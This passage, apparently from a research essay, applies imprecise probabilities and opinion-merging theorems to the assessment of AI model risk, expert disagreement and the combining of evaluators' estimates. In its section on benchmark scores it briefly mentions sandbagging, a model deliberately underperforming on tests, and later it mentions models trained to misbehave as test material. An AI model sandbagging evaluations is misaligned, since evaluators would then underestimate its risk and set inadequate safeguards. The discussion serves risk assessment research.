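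Later experiments vary the kind of message. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) studies attitudes to information with several possible interpretations. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva's description of an earlier version, the signal always points in the right direction but subjects don't know how strongly, and this uncertainty made departures from Bayes' rule significantly larger. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) also finds that ambiguous language changes how people respond. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025), a theoretical paper, explains departures from Bayes' rule as the behaviour of people with several priors.

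People also differ in whether they stick to their plans. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment that rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects. The paper sorts those who depart from the standard theory into resolute people, who carry out their original plan; sophisticated people, who foresee that they will want to change it and plan accordingly; and naive people, who don't foresee this. A resolute evaluator and a naive one could have the same range of credences both before and after a test, and only the resolute one would still release the model.

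## Whether more shared evidence narrows the range

If Ann and Ben start from the same set of priors, pool their evidence and use full conditioning, they will have the same range, though it may be too wide to be very useful. If they start from different sets, they may still disagree. Theorems on the merging of opinions support the common expectation that more evidence will narrow the range and resolve the disagreement, but only under conditions that someone assessing a risk may not meet.

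### When two opinions merge

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a single prior and watch the same coin. Both think its chance of heads is either 1/2 or 2/3, but Ann gives 2/3 a probability of 10% and Ben gives it 90%. Then 67 of the first 100 tosses land heads, a result about 363 times as probable if the chance is 2/3 as if it is 1/2. Ann's probability for 2/3 rises to 97.6% and Ben's to 99.97%, so the gap between them falls from 80 percentage points to about two.

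David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). They measured how far apart two probability functions are by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two functions assign to the same event. This distance is 0 if the functions are identical, and 1 if some event has probability 1 under one function and probability 0 under the other.

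Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state the theorem with three conditions on the evidence:

- It is *increasing*, so each stage adds to what people already know.
- It is *complete*, so it eventually settles every event to which the priors give a probability.
- It is *shared*, so Ben can update on any finding that Ann thinks possible.

Ann's prior must also be *absolutely continuous* with respect to Ben's, which means that any event with probability zero under his prior also has probability zero under hers. This includes events that no finite number of tosses could settle, such as the proportion of heads approaching exactly 2/3. If all these conditions hold, then under Ann's prior the distance between their updated opinions shrinks to zero with probability 1.

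Ben may not share Ann's confidence that their opinions will merge. Suppose Ann is certain that the coin is fair, while Ben gives 1/2 and 2/3 equal probability. Ann rules out everything that Ben rules out, so the theorem applies to her, and she is certain that his credence will converge to hers as the coin is tossed. But Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin is biased, in which case he will move towards 2/3 and she will stay at 1/2. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* notes that both people are certain that their opinions will merge if absolute continuity holds in both directions.

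Even then, the theorem describes what Ann and Ben expect, and they could both be wrong. Nielsen and Stewart quote Clark Glymour's objection that a related theorem, which says that Bayesians will converge to the truth, shows only that they are certain they will. In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proves a version that doesn't rely on either person's confidence. If two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the infinite future, either their forecasts merge or at least one forecaster will be discredited. If two thirds of the tosses land heads, Ann will be the one discredited.

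The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes, so Ann and Ben could satisfy all its conditions and still be far apart when they have to decide.

### Merging for a whole set of priors

Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the theorem to sets of priors in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (1990). As Stewart and Nielsen report in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, the extension requires the set to be closed and convex, with every member absolutely continuous with respect to every other. The set must also have finitely many extreme points, so it consists of a finite list of priors and all their weighted averages. An evaluator who can't choose between three experts' priors, and so keeps all three and every mixture of them, has such a set if no expert rules out anything that another allows.

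According to every member of such a set, the largest distance between any two members will, with probability 1, shrink to zero as shared evidence accumulates. When it does, the range of probabilities for every event shrinks to a single point.

It is enough to show that the listed priors merge. Updating a mixture of them gives a mixture of the updated priors, possibly with different weights. Two updated mixtures can't be further apart than the two updated listed priors that are furthest apart. There are finitely many pairs of listed priors, and each pair merges by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, so the largest distance in the whole set shrinks to zero.

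Any smaller set inside this one merges too, even if it isn't convex. So even if Ann and Ben have different sets, their ranges will shrink to the same point as long as a single set that meets the conditions contains both. The conditions are hard to relax. Schervish and Seidenfeld found that some larger sets merge only in weaker senses, so there may be no stage by which all the members have come close together.

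Isaac Levi proposed that a panel with conflicting opinions start its inquiry from the set of all weighted averages of those opinions. This is a weak consensus, but the panel can adopt it without prejudging who is right, and Levi expected ample data to strengthen it. Stewart and Nielsen see the merging theorems as support for that expectation.

### When the evidence is uncertain

These theorems assume that people learn each finding for certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that falls short of that. If an evaluator's new probability for a finding E is q, her new probability for a hypothesis H is

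q × p(H | E) + (1 − q) × p(H | not E).

Suppose the result in the test example arrives on a smudged printout, and Ann is 95% sure that the result is positive. The prior with d at +8 gives a risk of 0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 2% = 17.2%, and the prior with d at −8 gives 2.8%. Her range is therefore 2.8–17.2%, slightly narrower than if she could read the result clearly.

*Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) extends Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid". Evidence is solid when it leads both people to give the findings the same new probabilities, as when Ann and Ben both become 95% sure of what the printout says. Opinions don't always merge when the evidence is "fluid", meaning that the new probabilities also depend on what each person thought before.

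Stewart and Nielsen proved the corresponding result for sets. The set must meet Schervish and Seidenfeld's conditions, and every pair of its members must meet Huttegger's. Huttegger's conditions require solid evidence. They also require a person's present probability for a finding to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, and they limit how probable the evidence can make something she had considered almost impossible.

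The range then shrinks to a single probability, which need not be 0 or 1. In Stewart and Nielsen's illustration, an evaluator starts with a range of 10–90% for some event and ends at 80%. She would have expected to end at 0 or 1 if she had learned the findings for certain and they had eventually established whether the event occurred.

### Staying apart on the same evidence

Shared evidence can also push people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart say that a finding polarises two people over an event if it counts against the event for the person who thought it less likely, lowering their probability, and in favour of the event for the other, raising theirs.

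In one example, two polling experts consider an election with two parties, each of which has two candidates. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries and, without either reasoning badly, revise their estimates in opposite directions. One thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, who will face the other party's stronger one, and lowers the party's chance to 33%. The other thinks the first party has chosen the strongest candidate in the race, and raises its chance to 67%.

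Real people also polarise. In 1979, Charles Lord and colleagues gave people who disagreed about the death penalty the same set of conflicting studies on whether it deters crime. Each side became more confident of its original view. The psychologists Lee Ross and Craig Anderson later wrote that no imaginable standard for good reasoning could justify this. Nielsen and Stewart's example shows that Bayesian reasoning can produce this pattern, so polarisation alone doesn't prove that someone was irrational, though Lord's subjects may still have reasoned badly.

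The polling experts will agree once the votes are counted. Nielsen and Stewart's main theorem, the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, concerns people who see an endless stream of shared evidence. It still assumes the three conditions on the evidence but no longer requires one prior to be absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

Any prior P can be split into two parts by comparing it with another prior Q:

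P = δ × Pᵃ + (1 − δ) × Pˢ.

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pˢ gives probability 1 to some event to which Q gives probability 0. The weight δ measures the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. According to the theorem, someone with prior P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them growing to 1. She gives probability 0 to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or fluctuating forever.

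Ben gives the coin's two possible chances equal probability, and Ann is certain that it's fair. Half of Ben's prior is the same as Ann's. The other half gives probability 1 to the proportion of heads approaching 2/3, which Ann rules out. So δ is 1/2, and Ben thinks that he and Ann are as likely to polarise as to merge. The proof generalises this reasoning. On the Pᵃ part, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees merging. On the Pˢ part, Q gives probability zero to something that is certain under Pˢ, and conditioning never raises a probability of zero.

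Ann's dogmatism would be hard to detect from her predictions. She gives every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, so she can always update on what she sees. If the coin is biased, her probability for the next toss will never differ from Ben's by more than 1/6. The distance between their opinions grows to 1 because it also covers events in the infinite future. Two risk evaluators could therefore polarise in this sense and still give similar figures for the coming year.

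Ann could avoid the problem by giving the biased coin any probability above zero. If she started at one in a million and two thirds of the tosses landed heads, she would reach 50% after about 244 tosses. Nielsen and Stewart object that she can't do this for every possibility at once. When there are uncountably many possibilities, every prior has to give some of them probability zero, and rationality doesn't determine which ones.

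Nielsen and Stewart also argue that absolute continuity is a poor guide to how much people disagree. Ann's prior isn't absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's if she gives an event a probability of one in a million and he gives it zero, but it may be if she gives the event 99% and he gives it 1%. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe the condition as agreement on what events are possible, and their own proof of convergence leads them to doubt that the result is relevant. John Earman suggested that people may belong to the same scientific community partly because they rule out the same things. Nielsen and Stewart reply that such a definition can't show that real research communities meet the condition.

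The condition seems less troublesome than Nielsen and Stewart suggest when evaluators have a short list of hypotheses, because they can write the list down together and agree to give everything on it some probability. The condition is harder to satisfy if one of them later thinks of a possibility not on the list.

### A set too wide to learn

A set of priors can also fail to narrow even though none of its members rules anything out. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely a system is to cause harm the next time someone uses it. She thinks each use carries the same unknown chance of harm, independently of the others. A common choice for such problems is a *beta prior*, which treats the evaluator as if she had already seen s trials, a share t of which ended in harm. After k harms in n real trials, it gives the next use a probability of harm of

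(k + s × t) / (n + s).

The number s is the strength of the prior, since a larger s means that more trials are needed to move it. If her set contains every t between 0 and 1 but only one value of s, her bounds are

k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s).

The width of the range is s/(n + s), which shrinks as the number of trials grows, however many of them end in harm. If there have been no harms, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound falls as follows:

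| Harmless trials | Upper bound if s = 2 | Upper bound if s = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 98 | 2% | 9.3% |
| 998 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 19,998 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

With s at 2, an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 19,998 harmless trials. A single harm would raise the requirement to 29,998 trials. With s at 10, it takes 99,990 trials even without any harms. The evaluator has to choose s before seeing any data, so two people who see the same trials can report upper bounds that differ by a factor of almost five. The difference in percentage points still shrinks toward zero as the trials accumulate.

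She can learn despite starting with a range of 0–100%, because no prior in the set is very resistant to evidence. When s is 2, a prior estimate of 99.9% falls to 66.6% after one harmless trial.

If she puts no limit on s, her range stays at 0–100% however many trials she sees. Her set always contains priors so strong that those trials barely move them, some still close to 0% and others still close to 100%. Philosophers call this failure to narrow *belief inertia*. Every prior here would eventually move towards the observed frequency of harm, unlike the priors of exactly 0 and 1 in the earlier example of inertia.

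Any two of these beta priors are mutually absolutely continuous, so an evaluator who holds one expects its posterior to merge with the other's as shared evidence accumulates. But the set includes priors that need arbitrarily large amounts of evidence to shift substantially, so no finite amount is enough to shift them all. Schervish and Seidenfeld avoid this by requiring the set to have finitely many extreme points.

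The updating rule matters too. If the evaluator used the compromise rule from the previous section (with α at 0.5) instead of full conditioning, her upper bound would fall to 1 in 10,000 after about 6,900 harmless trials, even with no limit on s.

An evaluator's range can also be narrow for one use but wide for many. The evaluator with s at 2 who has seen 19,998 harmless trials has a range of 0–0.01% for harm on the next use, but 0–99.96% for at least one harm in the next million uses. Some of her priors imply that harm is practically impossible, while others imply an expected rate of about one in 10,000 uses, and 19,998 trials are too few to distinguish them.

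### Tests without outcomes

More evidence also won't narrow the range if it doesn't bear on what the evaluators disagree or are undecided about. In the test example, suppose Ann and Ben both know that their model tested positive, and both report 2–18%. They then test a million other models of the same kind, once each, but never find out which of them are harmful. About half the results are positive. All values of d predict these results equally well, so the range stays at 2–18%.

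This evidence is incomplete in the merging theorems' sense, because test results never settle whether a model is harmful. The priors have assigned the same probabilities to future test results from the start, and differ only in how they relate those results to harm.

Observed outcomes would help narrow the range, but only if the priors allow for learning about d. In the original example, each prior fixes d at its own value. The prior with d at +8 would still give 18% after a positive test even if every harmful model so far had tested negative. So with these priors, full conditioning leaves the range at 2–18% even if Ann and Ben observe the outcomes for all the other models.

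Now suppose that every prior in the set allows only two values for d, +8 and −8, and that the probability assigned to +8 ranges from 1% to 99% across the set. After a positive test result, the risk is 2% plus 16 percentage points times that probability, so it ranges from 2.2% to 17.8%. Even a million test results without outcomes would not change this range.

But suppose Ann and Ben obtain three models that others have already found to be harmful, and all three test positive. Harmful models test positive 90% of the time if d is +8 and 10% of the time if d is −8, so these results are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as probable if d is +8. The lowest probability for +8 rises from 1% to 88%. The range for their own model narrows to 16.1–18%, so they learn more about this risk from these three results than from a million results without known outcomes.

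### Dilation and distention

This evidence accumulates slowly, and a range can widen in the meantime. Stewart and Nielsen treat an increase in total variation distance, rather than dilation, as the short-run opposite of merging. They call it *distention* when every possible finding would increase the largest such distance between members of the set.

The test example dilates the risk of harm without any distention. Before the test, the priors differ most on whether the result will be right, meaning positive for a harmful model or negative for a harmless one. The prior with d at +8 gives this a probability of 58%, and the prior with d at −8 gives it 42%, a difference of 16 percentage points. A positive result is right exactly if the model is harmful, so after a positive the same two priors give harm probabilities of 18% and 2%, again 16 points apart. The disagreement about whether the result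 is right has become a disagreement about harm, but the largest disagreement in the set is no bigger than before.

Distention can also occur without dilation. Relabelled as a test for a harm, and written as counts out of ten, Stewart and Nielsen's example has two priors:

| | Harm, positive | Harm, negative | No harm, positive | No harm, negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
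| Prior Q | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

| | Range for harm | Largest distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 20–30% | 10 points |
| After a positive | 33–50% | 16.7 points |
| After a negative | 14–25% | 10.7 points |

The distance grows whatever the result, but the new range for harm never contains the old one. Stewart and Nielsen report that no other partition of these four possibilities would dilate any event either. Their paper also gives a different pair of priors for which a single test both increases the distance and causes dilation.

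Neither effect prevents merging later. In these examples, every prior gives each of the four possibilities a positive probability, so everyone would agree once they learned which one was true.

Stewart and Nielsen acknowledge that total variation is only one measure of how far apart opinions are. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two priors' probabilities. From P to Q, it is 0.069 before the test, 0.057 after a positive result and 0.035 after a negative one. By this measure, either result brings the set's members closer together, even though the test distends the set under total variation.

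Their argument shows that dilation doesn't conflict with the merging theorems, but it is little help to an evaluator who cares about a single harm. If her range for that harm has widened to 2–18%, it doesn't help her that the priors disagreed just as much about something else beforehand. Distention matters more to a panel that has to agree on many questions at once. Suppose one member of a panel has prior P, another has prior Q, and the panel can act only if its members are within ten points of each other on every question. They meet that standard before the test but fail it afterward, whatever the result, so anyone could stop them from acting by running the test and publishing the result.

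## Assessing the risk of AI models

AI developers typically manage dangerous capabilities by testing what a model can do and adding safeguards if the results cross a preset threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) argues that this approach doesn't measure the risk itself, so nobody can say how much of it the safeguards remove. Several groups have since published methods for estimating the risk directly. The field is young, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in it and attributes this to the pace of technological change.

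### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, compare two leading proposals. One of them, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in full, builds a separate model for each way in which harm could come about:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
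2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, mainly from past incidents.
4. Choose benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for AI models) that resemble the steps of the attack.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
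6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The expected yearly loss is roughly the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year, times the success rate, times the loss per success. If 50 attackers each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected loss is $2 million. If a new model raised this to 6 attempts per attacker and an 8% success rate, the expected loss would rise to $4.8 million.

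In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The modellers fit a probability distribution to each final answer. The simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal chances for each, draws a value for every factor from her distributions, and calculates the loss.

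Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. The expected loss was higher with the AI models of autumn 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

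The other proposal, from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of the variables pointing to it. Scenario models also use such networks to organise their factors, but this one would cover the wider system, including defences. It would be used to compute the probability that a threat crosses a threshold at which a developer would have to pause deployment or submit to an audit. The tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and where data are scarce, someone has to fill them in by judgement. The proposal is so far a research programme, and the network has not yet been built.

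### What a single distribution hides

Suppose an expert says that a step in an attack has a 10% chance of success and that anything from 2% to 18% is plausible. When modellers fit a distribution to her answer, they treat her as having a single prior, even though the answer looks like an imprecise credence of 2–18%. If the distribution is symmetrical, her probability that the next attempt succeeds is exactly 10%, and the distribution's spread only shows how readily she would revise that figure after seeing some attempts.

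A modeller who applied the same treatment to the test example, giving every value of d from −8 to +8 equal weight, would get an average risk of 10% both before and after the test, whatever the result. The whole distribution would show the simulated values spreading out after the test, but someone who compared only the average with a threshold would miss this. The shape of the spread would also depend on the equal weights, for which nobody has any evidence.

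Modellers also remove imprecision from their estimates when they assume that factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at the others. Checking every pair of factors for dependence is laborious, because five factors make 10 pairs and ten factors make 45. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its models leave out any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although a higher chance might attract more attackers.

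Suppose, for example, that there will be either 20 or 100 attackers, with equal probability, and that each makes one attempt. The success rate will be either 2% or 10%, also with equal probability.

| How the two factors are related | Expected number of successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| High success rates attract more attackers | 5.2 |
| Independent | 3.6 |
| Large numbers of attackers are mostly novices who fail | 2.0 |

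All three rows have the same average number of attackers (60) and the same average success rate (6%). The relationship between these two factors plays the same role as d in the test example. An evaluator who didn't know it could report 2 to 5.2 successful attacks. The model that treats the factors as independent gives 3.6.

Within a single attack, Murray and colleagues handle dependence better, because they ask for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded and then multiply. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The true chance of passing three steps is 36.5%, because attackers who pass one step are mostly skilled and so likely to pass the next. Multiplying the overall success rate of each step, which is 50%, gives only 12.5%. An expert who takes "the previous step succeeded"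 to mean that every earlier step succeeded gets 36.5%. If she considers only the step just before, she gets 33.6%, which is still much closer to the true chance than 12.5%.

All the scenarios assume that the benchmark scores show what the AI model can really do. The scores may be too low, either because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities or because the model deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the probability of such an underestimate would outweigh every other parameter if the risk models included it. Adding more scenarios doesn't protect against this error, since the risk estimates would be too low in all of them.

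Even an accurate score has to be translated into an estimate of harm, and only the experts' answers in the fifth step do this. Murray and colleagues found that the nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. The experts' estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark task became harder.

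The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times smaller. In the ransomware scenario, the humans' expected increase in total risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. Their stated reasons suggest that the gap came from doubts about how well test performance predicts harm. One benchmark consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and the simulated experts doubted that a model that had mastered them would be much use in a real attack.

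### Whether anyone uses sets of priors

None of these assessments uses a set of priors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions credal networks, which are Bayesian networks with sets of probabilities in their tables, and accepts that such methods represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly. It chooses ordinary Bayesian networks partly because the alternatives can be computationally demanding.

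That is a fair objection to a large credal network, but modellers could get some of the benefit with the software they already have. They could run the simulation once for each plausible way the factors might be related, as in the table above, and publish the results side by side. They could also publish each expert's results separately. The simulation already draws on one expert at a time, so they would mostly just need to keep the draws separate at the end.

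*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to publishing a range. It reanalyses an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified job applicants with names suggesting different races and genders. Under one common rule, a selection is discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. By that rule, one model discriminated between white and Black men in 55.4% of cases. With a cut-off of 66.6%, based on statistical significance, the figure was 20.7%. After allowing for sampling error, Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting that the probability of harm is between 19.67% and 56.70%.

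The two ends of this interval come from different definitions of harm, so both figures can be right at once. An imprecise credence, by contrast, is an interval for a single hypothesis. Even an evaluator who knew the outcome of every case would report nearly the same interval until somebody chose a definition. Still, readers learn more from the range than from most fairness evaluations. In the same paper, Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of published results on hiring tools and found that 21 gave only point estimates.

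### Studies of disagreement about AI risk

The largest recent study of expert opinion on AI risks is hard to use as evidence of disagreement, because its headline figures are averages. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, the highest being a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

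The panel's average probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are. With practical countermeasures, it was above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. These estimates cover AI in general, so they are of little use for assessing any particular model.

For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9–26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of expert opinion. If half of the 272 experts had said 3% and the other half 40%, the average would also have been 21.5%, but an ordinary confidence interval would have been narrower, about 19–24%, despite the sharp disagreement.

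The experts may also have had different catastrophes in mind. Saeri and colleagues point out that some might have focused on one type of harm, such as financial losses, perhaps because it is easy to quantify. They add that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they differ. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% probability to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

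The worried participant and the sceptic would still disagree widely after seeing strong evidence. Suppose both learned something they agreed was 100 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The worried participant's probability of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 96%, and the sceptic's from 0.12% to about 11%.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing optimists and pessimists together. They took arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, and used language models to break them down into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and checked whether one person could hold both.

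| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs in real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% |

The speakers' disagreements about existential risk and jobs were mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions and values mattered more in the disagreements about relationships. One guest did not dispute figures showing that AI companions reduce loneliness, but denied that a relationship with an artificial partner was the kind of good the figures were supposed to measure.

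Evidence about loneliness would not settle the second argument, which isn't about probability. The first argument is closer to the case of the two evaluators who read the same AI test in opposite ways. Some caution is needed, because podcast guests are not a random sample and people don't always state their reasons. In 76% of cases, the language models had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left out.

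None of these studies shows that the participants started with the same priors, and the opening figures in the adversarial collaboration make that very unlikely. So the agreement theorems give no grounds for calling any of the participants irrational. The studies also can't detect dilation, because participants had to report a single figure. Someone whose credence had widened from 10% to 2–18% could still have written 10%, and the change would not have been recorded.

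Murray and colleagues reasoned that an expert far from the consensus should be less sure of herself, and so give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of her range and her distance from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, which they took as a sign that some experts were over- or underconfident. That inference holds only if the experts are otherwise alike. An expert who reads the benchmark differently for good reasons can be far from the others and have a narrow range without being overconfident.

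Evaluators can use the theorems to narrow down why they disagree. If two evaluators have the same set of priors and the same total evidence, and both use full conditioning, their credence ranges must match. When the ranges differ, the evaluators can check these conditions one at a time.

### Finding out why two ranges differ

Before comparing estimates, the evaluators should make sure they are estimating the same harm, over the same period and number of uses, with the same safeguards in place. They can then save work by doing the checks in the order below, because each check is easier to interpret once the previous ones are done.

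| What may differ | Question to ask | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | What have you seen that I haven't? | Share the evidence itself, since ranges alone may not reveal it |
| Assumed link between evidence and harm | What would you have reported after the opposite result? | Collect evidence about the test, or report a range for each assumption |
| Updating rule | Which priors did you drop after the result, and why? | Apply both rules to the same priors, and choose one before the next test |
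| Decision rule | What would you do if you accepted my range? | Have whoever sets the threshold say which part of the range it applies to |

Suppose Ann works for a developer and Ben for an outside reviewer. Both put the risk at 10% before assessing the same model with the test from the earlier examples. Ann now reports 10–18% and Ben reports 2–18%.

Ann and Ben first check whether missing evidence explains their disagreement. If Ann is free to show Ben the test record, she should. If it is confidential, Ben can write down the range he would report after each possible result, and Ann can look up the entry for the result she saw. If that entry matches her own range, missing evidence explains the whole disagreement. In this case, the result was positive, Ben already knew that, and his entry is 2–18%, so they look for another explanation.

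When Ben asks what Ann would have reported after a negative result, she says 2–10%. Ben would have said 2–18% again. Her answer shows that, unlike Ben, she has ruled out the possibility that dangerous models test positive less often than safe ones.

As before, results on models already known to be dangerous or safe would help most. If no such models exist, Ann and Ben could use ones that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, although they may then argue about whether those resemble models that misbehave without such training. Until they have better evidence, they can at least publish both ranges with the assumption behind each. Murray and colleagues similarly think that publishing detailed estimates would let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

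Their updating rules can't explain the disagreement, because maximum-likelihood updating and full conditioning give the same range in the test example. If the rules gave different ranges, Ann and Ben would have to compare their lists of priors from before and after the result. Agreeing on a rule in advance is better, because someone who chooses a rule after seeing the result can also choose the range.

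Suppose Ann is persuaded and also adopts 2–18%. If the limit is 12%, they may still disagree about the release, because the limit doesn't specify which figure must be below 12%. Ben might apply it to the upper bound (18%) and Ann to the midpoint (10%). Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while lower bounds or rough directional estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to improve first.

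The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that neither the original impact assessment nor the guidelines that followed gave a method for calculating it. The paper warns of "risk hacking", in which companies that choose their own method arrive at a lower risk class than they should. A company with a probability range of 2–18% would have another way to do this if it couldSelect which point in the range to use.

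If two ranges still differ after all these checks, someone has made a mistake. Mistakes happen even in careful studies. In the ransomware study, one expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Outside review can catch some errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a test in which three of the twelve probabilities sent to a reviewer had been secretly falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and the figures were about attacks without AI, on which there is some historical evidence.

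### Combining opinions that remain different

Sometimes the checks reveal two sets of assumptions that nobody can yet rule out, and an organisation has to act on both evaluators' advice. Averaging their probabilities, the obvious solution, can produce an opinion that neither evaluator shares.

Suppose a model has two safeguards, and harm occurs only if both fail. Two evaluators, each with a single prior, are sure that the safeguards fail independently, but one thinks each safeguard fails 10% of the time and the other thinks 50%.

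| | First safeguard fails | Second safeguard fails | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First evaluator | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Second evaluator | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 13% |

If the averaged probabilities treated the safeguards as independent, the probability of both failing would be 30% × 30% = 9%. The averaged probability is instead 13%, which makes the failures correlated, even though independence was the one thing the evaluators agreed on. Someone who adopted the average and then learned that the first safeguard had failed would raise their probability that the second fails from 30% to 13/30, or about 43%, whereas neither evaluator would have changed their estimate.

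The scenario models average in this way because each draw of the simulation uses one expert's estimates for every factor. Drawing a new expert for each factor would give 9% with two safeguards. The relative difference grows with the number of factors. With five safeguards, using one expert per draw gives about 1.6%, while drawing a new expert for each factor gives about 0.24%.

Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler argue in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (2018) that a good compromise between equally competent people should stay within the range of their opinions and preserve any shared judgement that one fact is irrelevant to another. The average of their probabilities fails the second condition. Someone who held the average might spend the organisation's money to find out whether the first safeguard had failed before deciding what to do about the second, even though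 both evaluators would consider that information worthless.

The 43% has some justification, however. If one of the evaluators is right about both safeguards and nobody knows which, a failure of the first is evidence for the more pessimistic evaluator, who thought it five times as likely. A failure of the second then becomes more likely too. But if the evaluators disagree about each safeguard for separate reasons, a failure of the first may not be evidence about who is right on the second. Averaging assumes that the same evaluator is right about both, and nobody has argued for that assumption.

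Geometric averaging seems to avoid the problem. It multiplies the two evaluators' probabilities for each possible outcome, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here it gives each safeguard a 25% chance of failure and a 6.25% chance that both fail, which equals 25% × 25%.

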